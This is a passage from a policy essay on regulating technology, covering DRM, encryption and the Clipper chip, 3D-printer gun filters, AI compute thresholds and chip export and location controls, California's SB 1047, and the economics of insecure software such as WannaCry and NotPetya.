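J. Alex Halderman and Edward Felten, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* (2006) that such episodes are to be expected. Copy protection has to get onto the computers of people who gain nothing from it and stay there against their wishes, so its designers face the same problems as spyware writers and tend to find the same solutions. Halderman and Felten say they discovered the flaws about a month before the news broke but delayed disclosing them while they consulted lawyers about section 1201, the rule against circumvention. The delay left customers unaware of a danger on their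 own computers for that month.

Copy protection may still serve its purpose, though in recorded music it probably did the sellers little good. Laurina Zhang (2016), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, found that when the big record labels dropped it, sales of less popular albums rose by about 30%, while top sellers were largely unaffected. The evidence from computer games is more favorable. William Volckmann (2024), in *The Revenue Effects of Denuvo Digital Rights Management on PC Video Games*, studied a widely used protection system that hackers usually break eventually. He estimated that a game loses about 20% of its revenue on average if they break it soon after release, and almost nothing if it lasts twelve weeks. Protection that lasts three months therefore works for a company that makes most of its money in that time, even though it fails by Doctorow's standard.

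### Encryption

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. The encryption was strong, but the government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies that would release their halves to police with legal authority to tap a call. With every call, the chip sent a block of data that identified the chip and contained the call's key in encrypted form. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless that block passed a check.

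In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the check was too short. It was 16 bits long, so about one in 65,536 random blocks would pass. He calculated that a user could find a fake block that passed in about 42 minutes on average. The user could then use the government's own encryption, and police who intercepted the call would recover nothing. The flaw let the people the system was supposed to expose escape it, without letting outsiders listen in. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and the government gave up on them within a few years.

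The export limits that Bernstein and Junger fought in court mostly ended in January 2000, when the government let companies export most retail encryption products after a review. By then programmers abroad offered strong encryption, and US companies complained that the rules only sent customers to foreign competitors.

When the FBI again asked for access to encrypted phones and messages, fifteen computer scientists, including Blaze, responded with *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). The paper argued that guaranteed access conflicts with the good security practice of having a messaging program discard each key after use, so that a later theft doesn't expose earlier messages. Guaranteed access also adds complexity, which makes flaws more likely, and puts valuable keys in a few places, which attackers will then target. The paper added that if the US demands access, other governments will too.

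The Salt Typhoon intrusions, which became public in late 2024, illustrate how wiretap systems become targets. Hackers linked to the Chinese state entered the networks of at least nine US telecommunications companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said the hackers had copied some information that police had sought under court orders. A 1994 law requires telephone companies to make their networks ready for wiretaps, and the systems that serve those requests hold a list of the people the US is watching. The public record does not establish that the wiretap law let the hackers in, as some writers have concluded, since the hackers are known to have used ordinary flaws in network equipment. It does show that once inside, they wanted what was in the wiretap systems. In December 2024, US officials recommended end-to-end encryption to people at high risk, though the FBI had complained about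 it for years.

Police warned throughout that they would lose evidence. The US courts' annual wiretap reports, which offer a partial test, show that the loss was small for two decades after Clipper and then became substantial. In 2012 investigators reported for the first time that encryption had stopped them from reading intercepted messages, in four cases. In 2013 they encountered encryption in 41 of 3,576 wiretaps and could not read the messages in nine. In 2016 they encountered it in 125 of 3,168 wiretaps and could not read the messages in 101. By around 2020 encryption turned up in several hundred wiretaps a year, and investigators could seldom break it.

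These figures probably understate the problem, because investigators may not bother to request a wiretap they expect to be useless, and because the figures leave out seized phones. The FBI claimed that encryption had locked it out of nearly 7,800 seized devices in one year, but conceded in 2018 that it had overcounted. The Washington Post put the true number between 1,000 and 2,000. Police have also found ways around encryption. They buy tools that break into particular phones, and the FBI secretly ran an encrypted phone service called Anom, an operation that became public in 2021 and led to more than 800 arrests.

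Encryption is the strongest of Doctorow's cases, because a rule that weakens it exposes the people the rule is supposed to protect. A bank's customers use the same mathematics as a drug dealer, so weakening it for one weakens it for both. Not every restriction on software has this defect, and the one in the next case doesn't.

### Printers that refuse to print guns

Doctorow predicted in 2011 that 3D printing would provoke demands for locked machines. In March 2025 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, asked Creality, a large Chinese manufacturer, to add software to its printers that would recognise gun parts. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring printers sold in the state to block such parts, and legislators in Washington state and California introduced similar bills in the same session. As introduced, California's AB 2047 would have the state's justice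 department certify detection software, limit sales to printers that use it, and make it a crime to disable it. A 2025 New York assembly bill would instead have required background checks for buyers of printers capable of making guns.

The security argument from encryption has little force here, because blocking pistol frames does not make a printer easier to break into. Rice's theorem does not really apply either, since a design file usually describes a fixed shape and does not run like a program. But a shape does not reveal its purpose. A barrel is a tube, and a trigger looks much like other small levers. Someone can also cut a design into pieces, add material to file off later, or change it slightly until the software accepts it. A filter strict enough to catch all of this would also block plumbing parts and toys.

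Many colour copiers and image-editing programs will not copy or edit banknotes, and this seems to deter casual counterfeiters without causing much inconvenience. But there are few banknote designs, and central banks print marks on them for the machines to recognise, whereas designers of illegal guns will not mark their files. The copiers also support Doctorow's suspicions, because many colour laser printers put nearly invisible yellow dots on each page that identify the machine, and most owners don't know this.

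The bigger problem for the printer bills is that hobbyists can build a 3D printer from common parts and run it with free software. A law that covers only the factory's software will miss those machines. To reach them, the law has to forbid people from changing the software on printers they built themselves. California's criminal penalty for disabling the filter already resembles section 1201. If the software must check designs against an updated list, the printer may also need to stay online and reveal what its owner is making.

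Still, a filter on cheap printers would probably stop some teenagers and impulsive buyers, who would not assemble a printer or learn to disguise a file. Whether that is worth the burden on everyone else depends on data nobody has, such as how many people who commit crimes with printed guns made them on an unmodified printer.

### Counting chips instead of inspecting programs

Doctorow's argument assumes that the dangerous program will run on the computers everyone owns, but training the most advanced AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips running together for months. Nvidia designs most of those chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. The supply chain therefore has chokepoints where a rule can apply to a few companies without applying to everyone else.

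Lawmakers usually decide which AI models to cover by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. The most common threshold in the US is 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used it to decide which developers had to report to the government, and California used it in its frontier AI law of 2025. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

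These thresholds are far beyond home computing, as a rough calculation shows. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations would take a single chip about 7,900 years, or 25,000 chips about four months. A good gaming card that sustained 10^14 operations a second would need more than 30,000 years. The thresholds also avoid the problem posed by Rice's theorem, because a regulator can count operations without working out what the finished program will do.

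Critics say compute thresholds become less useful over time. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between training compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models have repeatedly outperformed older ones many times their size, and developers can improve a finished model without adding to its training compute by letting it reason for longer on each question. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler answered this sort of criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that a threshold should be used only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that other evidence should settle what their developers must do. That is a sensible use, but it still requires legislatures, which are slow, to keep revising the threshold.

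Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explained that the US export rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, a level that officials believed no model had yet reached. The rule exempted published weights, and also any closed model trained with less computing than the largest open-weight model. This second exemption would have widened as open models advanced. The rule's drafters in effect accepted Hughes's old point that border controls cannot stop the spread of software that anyone can download.

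### The rule on remote access

The Trump administration never enforced that rule and repealed it through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The repeal removed the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) noted, so the US now relies on controlling chips and access to them.

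NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported that since October 2022 companies have generally needed a licence to sell advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The new rule, section 744.24, closes this gap by requiring a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12,000,000 "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP) at one data centre or across several that work as a unit.

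TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes the same figure to TechCrunch. On the assumptions used above, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule thus covers customers with far less computing power than the largest training runs use, though still far more than any household has. The rule it replaced had a similar allowance for small buyers, under which each recipient could receive chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

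Chip rules sometimes affect home users. In October 2023 the US extended its export controls to Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, and Nvidia made a slower version for China. But the rule governed sales abroad, and nobody in the US needed permission to own the card.

Some of the monitoring that Doctorow feared also reappears in the data centre. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warned that operators may have to learn who their customers' customers are and how they use the computing they rent. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) pointed out that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. Somebody has to establish that a customer is running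 one of these and not training a language model, so the government has to distinguish between particular programs after all. These burdens fall on companies that rent out hundreds of chips, and they are much easier to justify for those companies than for laptop owners.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has the power to do this. It notes the bureau's earlier advice that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it once thought it needed such a law.

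### Chips that report where they are

Smuggling is the other way to evade an export control. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man they accused of sending more than $300 million worth of AI servers to China with papers that gave Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting such diversion.

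The strictest version checks a chip's location by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it can sign. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The bill does not require this method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, pointed out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 would also allow periodic inspections, and objected that a company with time to prepare could move incriminating equipment first.

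Nvidia attacked built-in controls in August 2025, while Congress was considering the bill. China was then accusing the company of hiding backdoors in its chips, as PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) noted. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that such controls would help hackers, and cited the Clipper chip as a historical lesson. It rejected the comparison with phone features that let owners locate or wipe their devices, because owners choose to use those features.

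Clipper is a good analogy for a kill switch but a poor one for a location check. Clipper gave a third party a way into private conversations, and a kill switch would let a third party shut down a hospital's computers. A location check would do neither. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) stressed that the bill would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. Blaze's discovery is still relevant to location checks, because it showed that people who possess a device can defeat a control built into it, and smugglers would have the chips for years.

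Nvidia's objection to tracking has also weakened. Its industry association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not confirm this. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December Nvidia was requiring smaller cloud companies outside the US to install its chip-tracking software. It also reports that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed.

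Infobae reported that Foster already plans to go further, with a bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. That would be close to the kill switch Nvidia warned about. Controls on sales led to controls on rental and then to location checks, and licences for running the chips may come next, much as Doctorow predicts in his fifth step. So far, though, each addition has applied to data-centre hardware, and none has required people to give up control of their own computers.

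### How long the chokepoint lasts

A chokepoint in the chip supply helps only while a dangerous capability needs many chips, and the number needed is falling. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every eight months (plausibly five to fourteen). At the eight-month rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1/64 as many in four years. About 125 H100s could then train it in a year, well below the new rule's threshold, and faster chips would reduce the number further. The decline may be slower for small developers, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the improvement appears only in large training runs.

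Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why the chokepoint still has some value despite this. Better methods let more people reach existing capabilities, but they also let whoever has the most chips reach new ones first. A government that watches the largest developers should therefore see a dangerous capability before it becomes cheap and have some time to prepare defences. The length of that period is uncertain and could be as little as a year or two.

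Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the interval can be even shorter when a developer publishes the weights. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a single consumer graphics card matched the best systems of about a year earlier. Limits on chips can still restrict how many copies someone runs at once, which matters for a large fraud or hacking campaign, but they do little about a harm that a single copy could help cause. Once the weights are on home computers, a government that wants to stop people from running the model would have to control the machines themselves. This is Doctorow's problem again, and it is why some writers have proposed monitoring computing worldwide. A rule at the chokepoint therefore has to work before the weights are published.

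## The knowledge argument: punish harmful uses, do not license tools

Officials who apply a rule before a developer publishes a model's weights have to judge the model before anyone has seen how people will use it. According to the knowledge objection, they will judge badly, rejecting useful tools and missing the real dangers.

### Hayek on scattered knowledge

The premise comes from Hayek (1945), who argued in his essay on economic planning, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, that no planner can ever possess the facts needed to run an economy, because those facts exist only as scattered and partly contradictory pieces in many people's heads. Much of this knowledge isn't scientific. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about short-lived opportunities. Statistics cannot capture such details, so Hayek wanted planners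 to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

That person also needs some information about the rest of the world, which prices provide. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of people use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

The essay supports less than its admirers sometimes assume. Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge. No official has the scattered knowledge of which businesses will want a coding assistant and what for, but whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus is mostly a scientific question that researchers can test in a laboratory. Prices also leave out externalities, and Hayek wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that factory smoke and noise call for some substitute for the price mechanism.

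### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer (2016) applied similar reasoning to new technology in *Permissionless Innovation*. He proposed that people should be free to experiment with inventions by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict an invention should have to make a compelling case that it will seriously harm society. He contrasted this with the precautionary principle, under which developers must first show that their invention will do no harm.

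His main argument is that people don't see the benefits they lose to regulation. When a regulator approves a bad product, the victims complain, but when it blocks a good one, the people who would have used it never find out what they lost. Thierer's example is a 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which warned students that it was illegal to use the ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, for commercial profit. The officials behind that rule probably could not imagine online shops or search engines, which appeared soon after the government allowed commercial use in the early 1990s. This is good evidence that experts fail to foresee how people will use a general tool, but weaker evidence about licensing, because the government had paid for the network and was setting terms for its own property.

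Thierer also describes Free World Dialup (FWD), an American start-up that offered free calls over the internet. Its lawyers asked the federal telecommunications regulator to confirm that the telephone rules did not apply. The regulator agreed, but Jonathan Askin, one of those lawyers, says it took 18 months and that Skype, whose foreign founders had not asked anybody, gained a two-year lead. The dates don't fit this account very well. FWD petitioned in February 2003 and won in February 2004, about six months after Skype's launch. The delay may have hurt FWD, but Skype was also easier to use.

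Proponents also argue that people discover remedies, as well as uses, by trial and error. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer remarked that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and cars, which were all dangerous at first and became safer because engineers learned from failures. That is true, but the US government has also certified aircraft and pilots since the 1920s. When investigators find out why a plane crashed, regulators can order the repair on every aircraft of that type. Early crashes also killed mostly people who had chosen to fly, so the experiment harmed few outsiders.

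Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, kept the same default for AI, though he accepted that a few applications, such as pervasive police use of facial recognition, might need precaution. He had never claimed the default was absolute. In his book, he accepts that governments restrict uranium and bazookas, and says precaution may make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. The book doesn't explain what to do when a harm meets only some of these tests. This is a serious gap because people who want rules for advanced AI mostly worry about harms that would be catastrophic and irreversible but may be neither probable nor immediate.

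### What existing law can punish

Permissionless innovation still allows legal remedies after harm occurs, and Thierer lists several that already apply to new products. People can sue a manufacturer for a defective device or a company that breaks its promises, "Peeping Tom" laws cover a neighbour who spies with a drone, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In his essay for the James Madison Institute, Barkley claimed that state laws already prohibit almost all harmful uses of AI, and summed up the approach as "punish harmful conduct, not generalized capability".

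These remedies work well if the victim can soon tell what went wrong and who did it. They work less well against an anonymous hacker abroad, or when an injury takes twenty years to appear. They are also designed to exclude forecasts of harm. The FTC's policy on unfairness, which Thierer quotes with approval, requires a substantial injury and does not count merely speculative harms.

Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, stated a more moderate version for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He accepted that new regulation will be necessary where current law is inadequate and there is a substantial market failure. An externality is a textbook market failure, so his test would allow many rules. He opposed regulating before anyone has established whether there is a problem and what it is.

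### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge accepted that nobody can foresee what a technology will do, but argued that waiting to find out makes it harder to control. While a technology is new, a society can easily change it but does not yet know what needs changing. By the time the harms are plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He noted that an early British royal commission on the motor car thought dust from untarred roads was the car's most serious problem. When congestion and exhaust fumes turned out to matter more, cities already depended on cars.

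Leaded petrol shows how much harm waiting can do. American companies began selling it in 1923, and several workers who made the additive died the next year. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General reported in 1926 that it had no good grounds for a ban, though it asked for further study. For decades afterwards the industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, maintained that critics had to prove harm before anyone restricted the product, much the same burden of proof that Thierer recommends. The US did not finish removing lead from petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Lawsuits helped little in the meantime, because a child with lead in the blood could not show which driver or refinery had put it there.

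Thierer's side can answer that software is easier to change than a road network. A company that runs a program on its own servers can repair it for every customer overnight. This answer is good for online services but poor for published weights, which nobody can recall. Collingridge's own remedy was for people who cannot predict the consequences of a decision to prefer choices they can easily reverse. He did not propose banning new technology or allowing all of it.

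### When screening pays

Suppose inventors produce 100 new products, of which 95 are harmless and worth 10 units each to society. The other five are worth nothing and do 60 units of harm each. If the government lets everyone sell, society gains 950 units and loses 300, for a net gain of 650.

Now suppose a regulator screens every product before release. It stops 80% of the harmful ones but refuses 10% of the harmless ones. The delay reduces the value of each approved product by 15%, and administration costs 1 unit per product. The approved harmless products are worth 95 × 0.9 × 10 × 0.85, or about 727.

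| | Free release | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Value of harmless products | 950 | 727 |
| Harm done | −300 | −60 |
| Administration | 0 | −100 |
| **Net benefit** | **650** | **567** |
| **Net benefit if one product does 600 of harm** | **110** | **459** |

Thierer is right in the first case. The regulator prevents most of the harm, but the losses from its mistakes and delays are larger. The last row changes only the harm done by one of the five harmful products, from 60 units to 600. Total harm under free release rises to 840, and screening becomes much better than free release, even though the regulator is no better at judging products. With these figures, screening is better whenever total harm under free release exceeds about 404.

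A defender of the knowledge argument should object to the 80% figure, because the argument depends on regulators being unable to tell which products are dangerous. If the screen stops only 40% of the harmful products, it nets about 123 in the second case, barely more than free release. A defender could also object that harm rarely happens all at once. If the authorities can withdraw each bad product after it has done a third of its damage, free release again does better, netting 670 against about 571. The case for waiting is therefore sound as long as harms are bounded or somebody can stop them partway. It fails if a single mistake can be enormous and irreversible and the screeners have some real ability to spot it.

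### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that set off the best-known dispute over whether to regulate AI models or their uses. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, along with models made by expensive further training of one of these. It was concerned with "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers of covered models had several duties:

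- Before training, they had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure that they could shut the model down.
- Before release, they had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent this. They could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained.
- Each year from 2026 they had to hire an outside auditor. They also had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

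The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation hurt someone or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. The bill imposed a duty of care that applied before any harm, but it did not create a licence in the usual sense, because no official had to approve a model before its release.

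Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found the Google Brain research group, was among the bill's most prominent opponents. He argued in TIME that legislators should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and the motor's manufacturer cannot control which. In a statement on the US Senate's website, Ng wrote that he wanted medical devices and self-driving cars to be safe and underwriting software to be fair, and that governments could regulate them accordingly. Like Thierer, Ng wants the law to concentrate on uses, but his position leaves room for required tests and other ex ante rules, as long as they apply to the finished product.

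Ng's comparison works for a hospital that buys diagnostic software, because a company designs that product and a regulator can inspect it, but it works badly for a person who asks a model for help with a cyberattack. In that case there is no manufacturer between the model and the crime, so the only "application" left to regulate is the criminal's own conduct, which is already illegal. The threat of prison may not deter someone willing to cause mass casualties.

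Developers of open models worried more specifically about the bill's requirement that they test for what other people might do to a model after its release, including removing its safeguards. Developers who publish weights can't monitor users and block dangerous ones, as a company that keeps its model on its own servers can, so they would have to show that the model was safe enough even if people tried to misuse it. The research company Answer.AI claimed in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) that an earlier version of the bill would cover almost no large models as written, and that a version which did cover them would block large open-source models entirely. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune (2024) that AI policy "must empower open-source development" and that the bill fell short.

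Supporters could point to limits in the final text. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so it did not extend to other people's downloads. Developers had to take reasonable care but did not have to guarantee safety. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The bill also reserved one of the nine seats on its new oversight board for a member of the open-source community. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called it a "commonsense measure" that codified commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

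With these limits, the bill would not have burdened hobbyists, as critics charged, because hobbyists do not spend $100 million on training. But a company like Meta might still have decided that publishing large open models was no longer worth the legal risk. Ng also complained in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that the requirements were unclear, and this was partly true even of the final text. It counts a fine-tuned copy (one trained further on extra data) as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excludes the cheap alterations that worried people most, which was probably a drafting error.

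Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it selected models by their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He warned that this could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them.

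His two complaints call for opposite remedies. If small models can be just as dangerous, the law should cover more models and require tests of what each can do, which would be harder on open-source developers than SB 1047 was. If the bill burdened harmless functions, the law should apply to particular uses, as Ng wanted. But the same model may be able to edit letters and write malicious software, and its developer releases both abilities together. The bill's defenders could also say that it used size only to pick out the models that needed testing, as Heim and Koessler recommend.

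Newsom did not adopt Thierer's position either. He agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, and he called for "proactive guardrails" based on evidence. Fortune (2024) reported that he proposed having researchers led by Li work out the basis for future legislation. California's SB 53 of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Illinois restricted a particular use in 2025 by barring companies from offering AI as a therapist.

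## The externality argument, worked through on insecure software

The dispute over SB 1047 was about harms that had not happened yet. Insecure software has harmed third parties for decades, so it is a better test of the externality argument.

The argument goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he reasoned that people decide how much of something to do by comparing their own costs and benefits, and do too much of it if part of the cost falls on someone else. One of his examples was a railway whose engines throw sparks into the woods beside the line. He proposed a tax equal to the harm. If each trip burns £5 worth of trees, a £5 tax makes the company cancel trips that are worth less than the fuel and trees combined. He also proposed subsidies for activities that benefit strangers.

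Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the people involved can often settle the matter themselves. Suppose a rancher's cattle trample a neighbour's crops, and a fence would cost less than the crops are worth. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he will build the fence to avoid paying. If he isn't liable, the farmer will pay for the fence. The fence goes up either way, and the law only decides who pays for it. This works only if both sides know their rights and bargaining takes little time and money. Coase knew that it often takes a lot, and he thought the law then matters a great deal.

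### One unpatched computer

Suppose a computer needs a patch, an update that closes a security flaw. Installing it costs the owner 10 in time and disruption. It saves the owner 4 in expected losses and saves strangers 30, because criminals take over unpatched machines and use them to attack other people. Installing the patch would have a net benefit of 24, but the owner would lose 6 and so doesn't install it.

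A Pigouvian tax of 30 on unpatched computers would persuade the owner to patch, since leaving the flaw open would now cost 34. Any tax above 6 would persuade this owner, but 30 is the right amount because it also leads other owners to the right choice. A hospital that could fix the flaw only by replacing an old scanner for 50 would pay the tax and keep the scanner, which is also the cheaper choice for society.

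Under Coase's conditions, the tax is unnecessary. If one neighbour bore the whole loss of 30, she could offer the owner 15 to install the patch, and both would gain. If she had a legal right not to be attacked, the owner would install the patch to avoid compensating her.

If the loss is spread over a million strangers and the units are dollars, each loses three thousandths of a cent, which isn't worth the time it takes to write an email. They don't know which computer will attack them and can't check whether its owner has installed the patch. Each would also prefer to let the others pay.

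These tiny losses add up when many people neglect their computers. If a million owners face the same costs, none of them patches, and the harm spreads evenly among them, each loses 30 through the others' neglect and 4 through their own. They would all be better off paying 10 to patch, yet whatever the others do, each saves 6 by not patching. A libertarian who thinks law should rest on consent has some reason to accept a rule that gets everyone to patch, because every owner would gain 24 from it.

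A rule is only one solution. If a software company makes patches install automatically overnight, the owner's cost may fall from 10 to 1, giving the owner a selfish reason to accept them. Internet providers can also deal with thousands of infected customers at once, so the victims don't have to find them.

### Who pays for malware

*The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by the security researchers Anderson and Moore, compares network insecurity to air pollution and traffic congestion. It repeats a point the economist Hal Varian made about antivirus software in 2000. A sensible consumer might spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping their hard disk, but might not spend it to stop a virus from using their computer to attack a company's website, which is what viruses typically did at the time.

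Banking provides some evidence that it matters who bears the loss. In the United States, a bank generally had to refund a disputed card payment unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually reject complaints by claiming that their cash machines were secure. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, which Anderson and Moore attribute to staff who grew careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. The theory predicts this result, though a comparison of two countries can't rule out other explanations.

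Some bad software results from buyers' lack of information rather than from an externality. Buyers usually can't tell a secure program from an insecure one, so they won't pay more for security and sellers have little reason to provide it. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in used cars, where buyers who can't recognise a good car will pay only the price of a bad one. The harm here falls on the customer, who is a party to the sale. Better information might solve this problem, but it would not solve an externality, because even a fully informed owner would not spend 10 on security for a benefit of 4.

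The most careful attempt to sort these costs is by van Eeten and Bauer (2008), in *Economics of Malware*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They and their colleagues interviewed 57 professionals in 2007, from internet providers, banks, software companies and other organisations, and asked what each gained or lost by fighting malicious software. They found three situations:

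- Some users bear the whole cost of their own security decisions. This is efficient but rare, because computers on the internet depend on one another so much.
- Some costs fall on a company that can do something about them. Many banks refund customers who lose money to online fraud, and banks can also make their payment systems safer. The customer's carelessness then costs the bank money, but overall security may be close to the right level.
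- Other costs fall on people who can't influence them. An online shop under attack from thousands of infected home computers can buy protection, but can't clean the computers.

Internet providers have some incentive to deal with infected customers, because other networks may block a provider's mail if its customers' machines send spam. Many providers therefore cut infected customers off until they fix the problem. But the complaints that providers received covered only a small fraction of the infected machines on their networks. All the businesses in the study suffered some consequences of the trouble they caused others, though often too few to change what they did.

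These findings weaken the simple comparison with pollution, and van Eeten and Bauer add two qualifications. Unlike a polluting factory, the owner of an infected computer doesn't profit from the harm. The profit goes to a criminal, and the owner is a victim too. Many owners also underestimate the danger to themselves, not realizing that a machine open to one kind of malware is also open to the kind that steals passwords. In the example above, the patch might save the owner 12 when the owner believes it saves 4, in which case a warning would be enough to persuade the owner to install it.

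The study relies on companies' own accounts, including the banks' claim to refund all such losses, a claim other researchers doubted. It also predates the spread of ransomware, which locks a computer owner's files until the owner pays. Ransomware raises the private benefit of patching, so the externality on an ordinary office computer may now be smaller than it was in 2007.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

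WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself from one Windows machine to another, appeared on 12 May 2017 and infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England's health service. The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, reported an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The health department later put the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide loss go up to about $4 billion.

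NotPetya followed on 27 June. According to the US and British governments, the Russian military launched it against Ukraine. It arrived through a hijacked update to a Ukrainian accounting program and then spread to companies around the world. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the drug maker Merck lost several times that. A former White House official told Wired that the total damage was about $10 billion.

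Both attacks used a flaw that Microsoft had patched on 14 March, 59 days before WannaCry. WannaCry could not use the flaw to infect a patched computer, so a large part of the loss fell on organisations that had not patched their own machines. The totals therefore overstate the externality. But the patients who lost appointments had no say in when hospitals installed updates, so their loss was external.

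NotPetya is better evidence for the theory because it also stole passwords from the computers it infected and used them to log in to others. This meant one unpatched machine could bring down a network of patched ones. Anderson and Moore compare this sort of weakness to a medieval town in which each family guards a stretch of the wall, so everyone's safety depends on the laziest family. Haulage firms whose lorries waited outside Maersk's closed terminals lost money too. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the $10 billion such outsiders lost.

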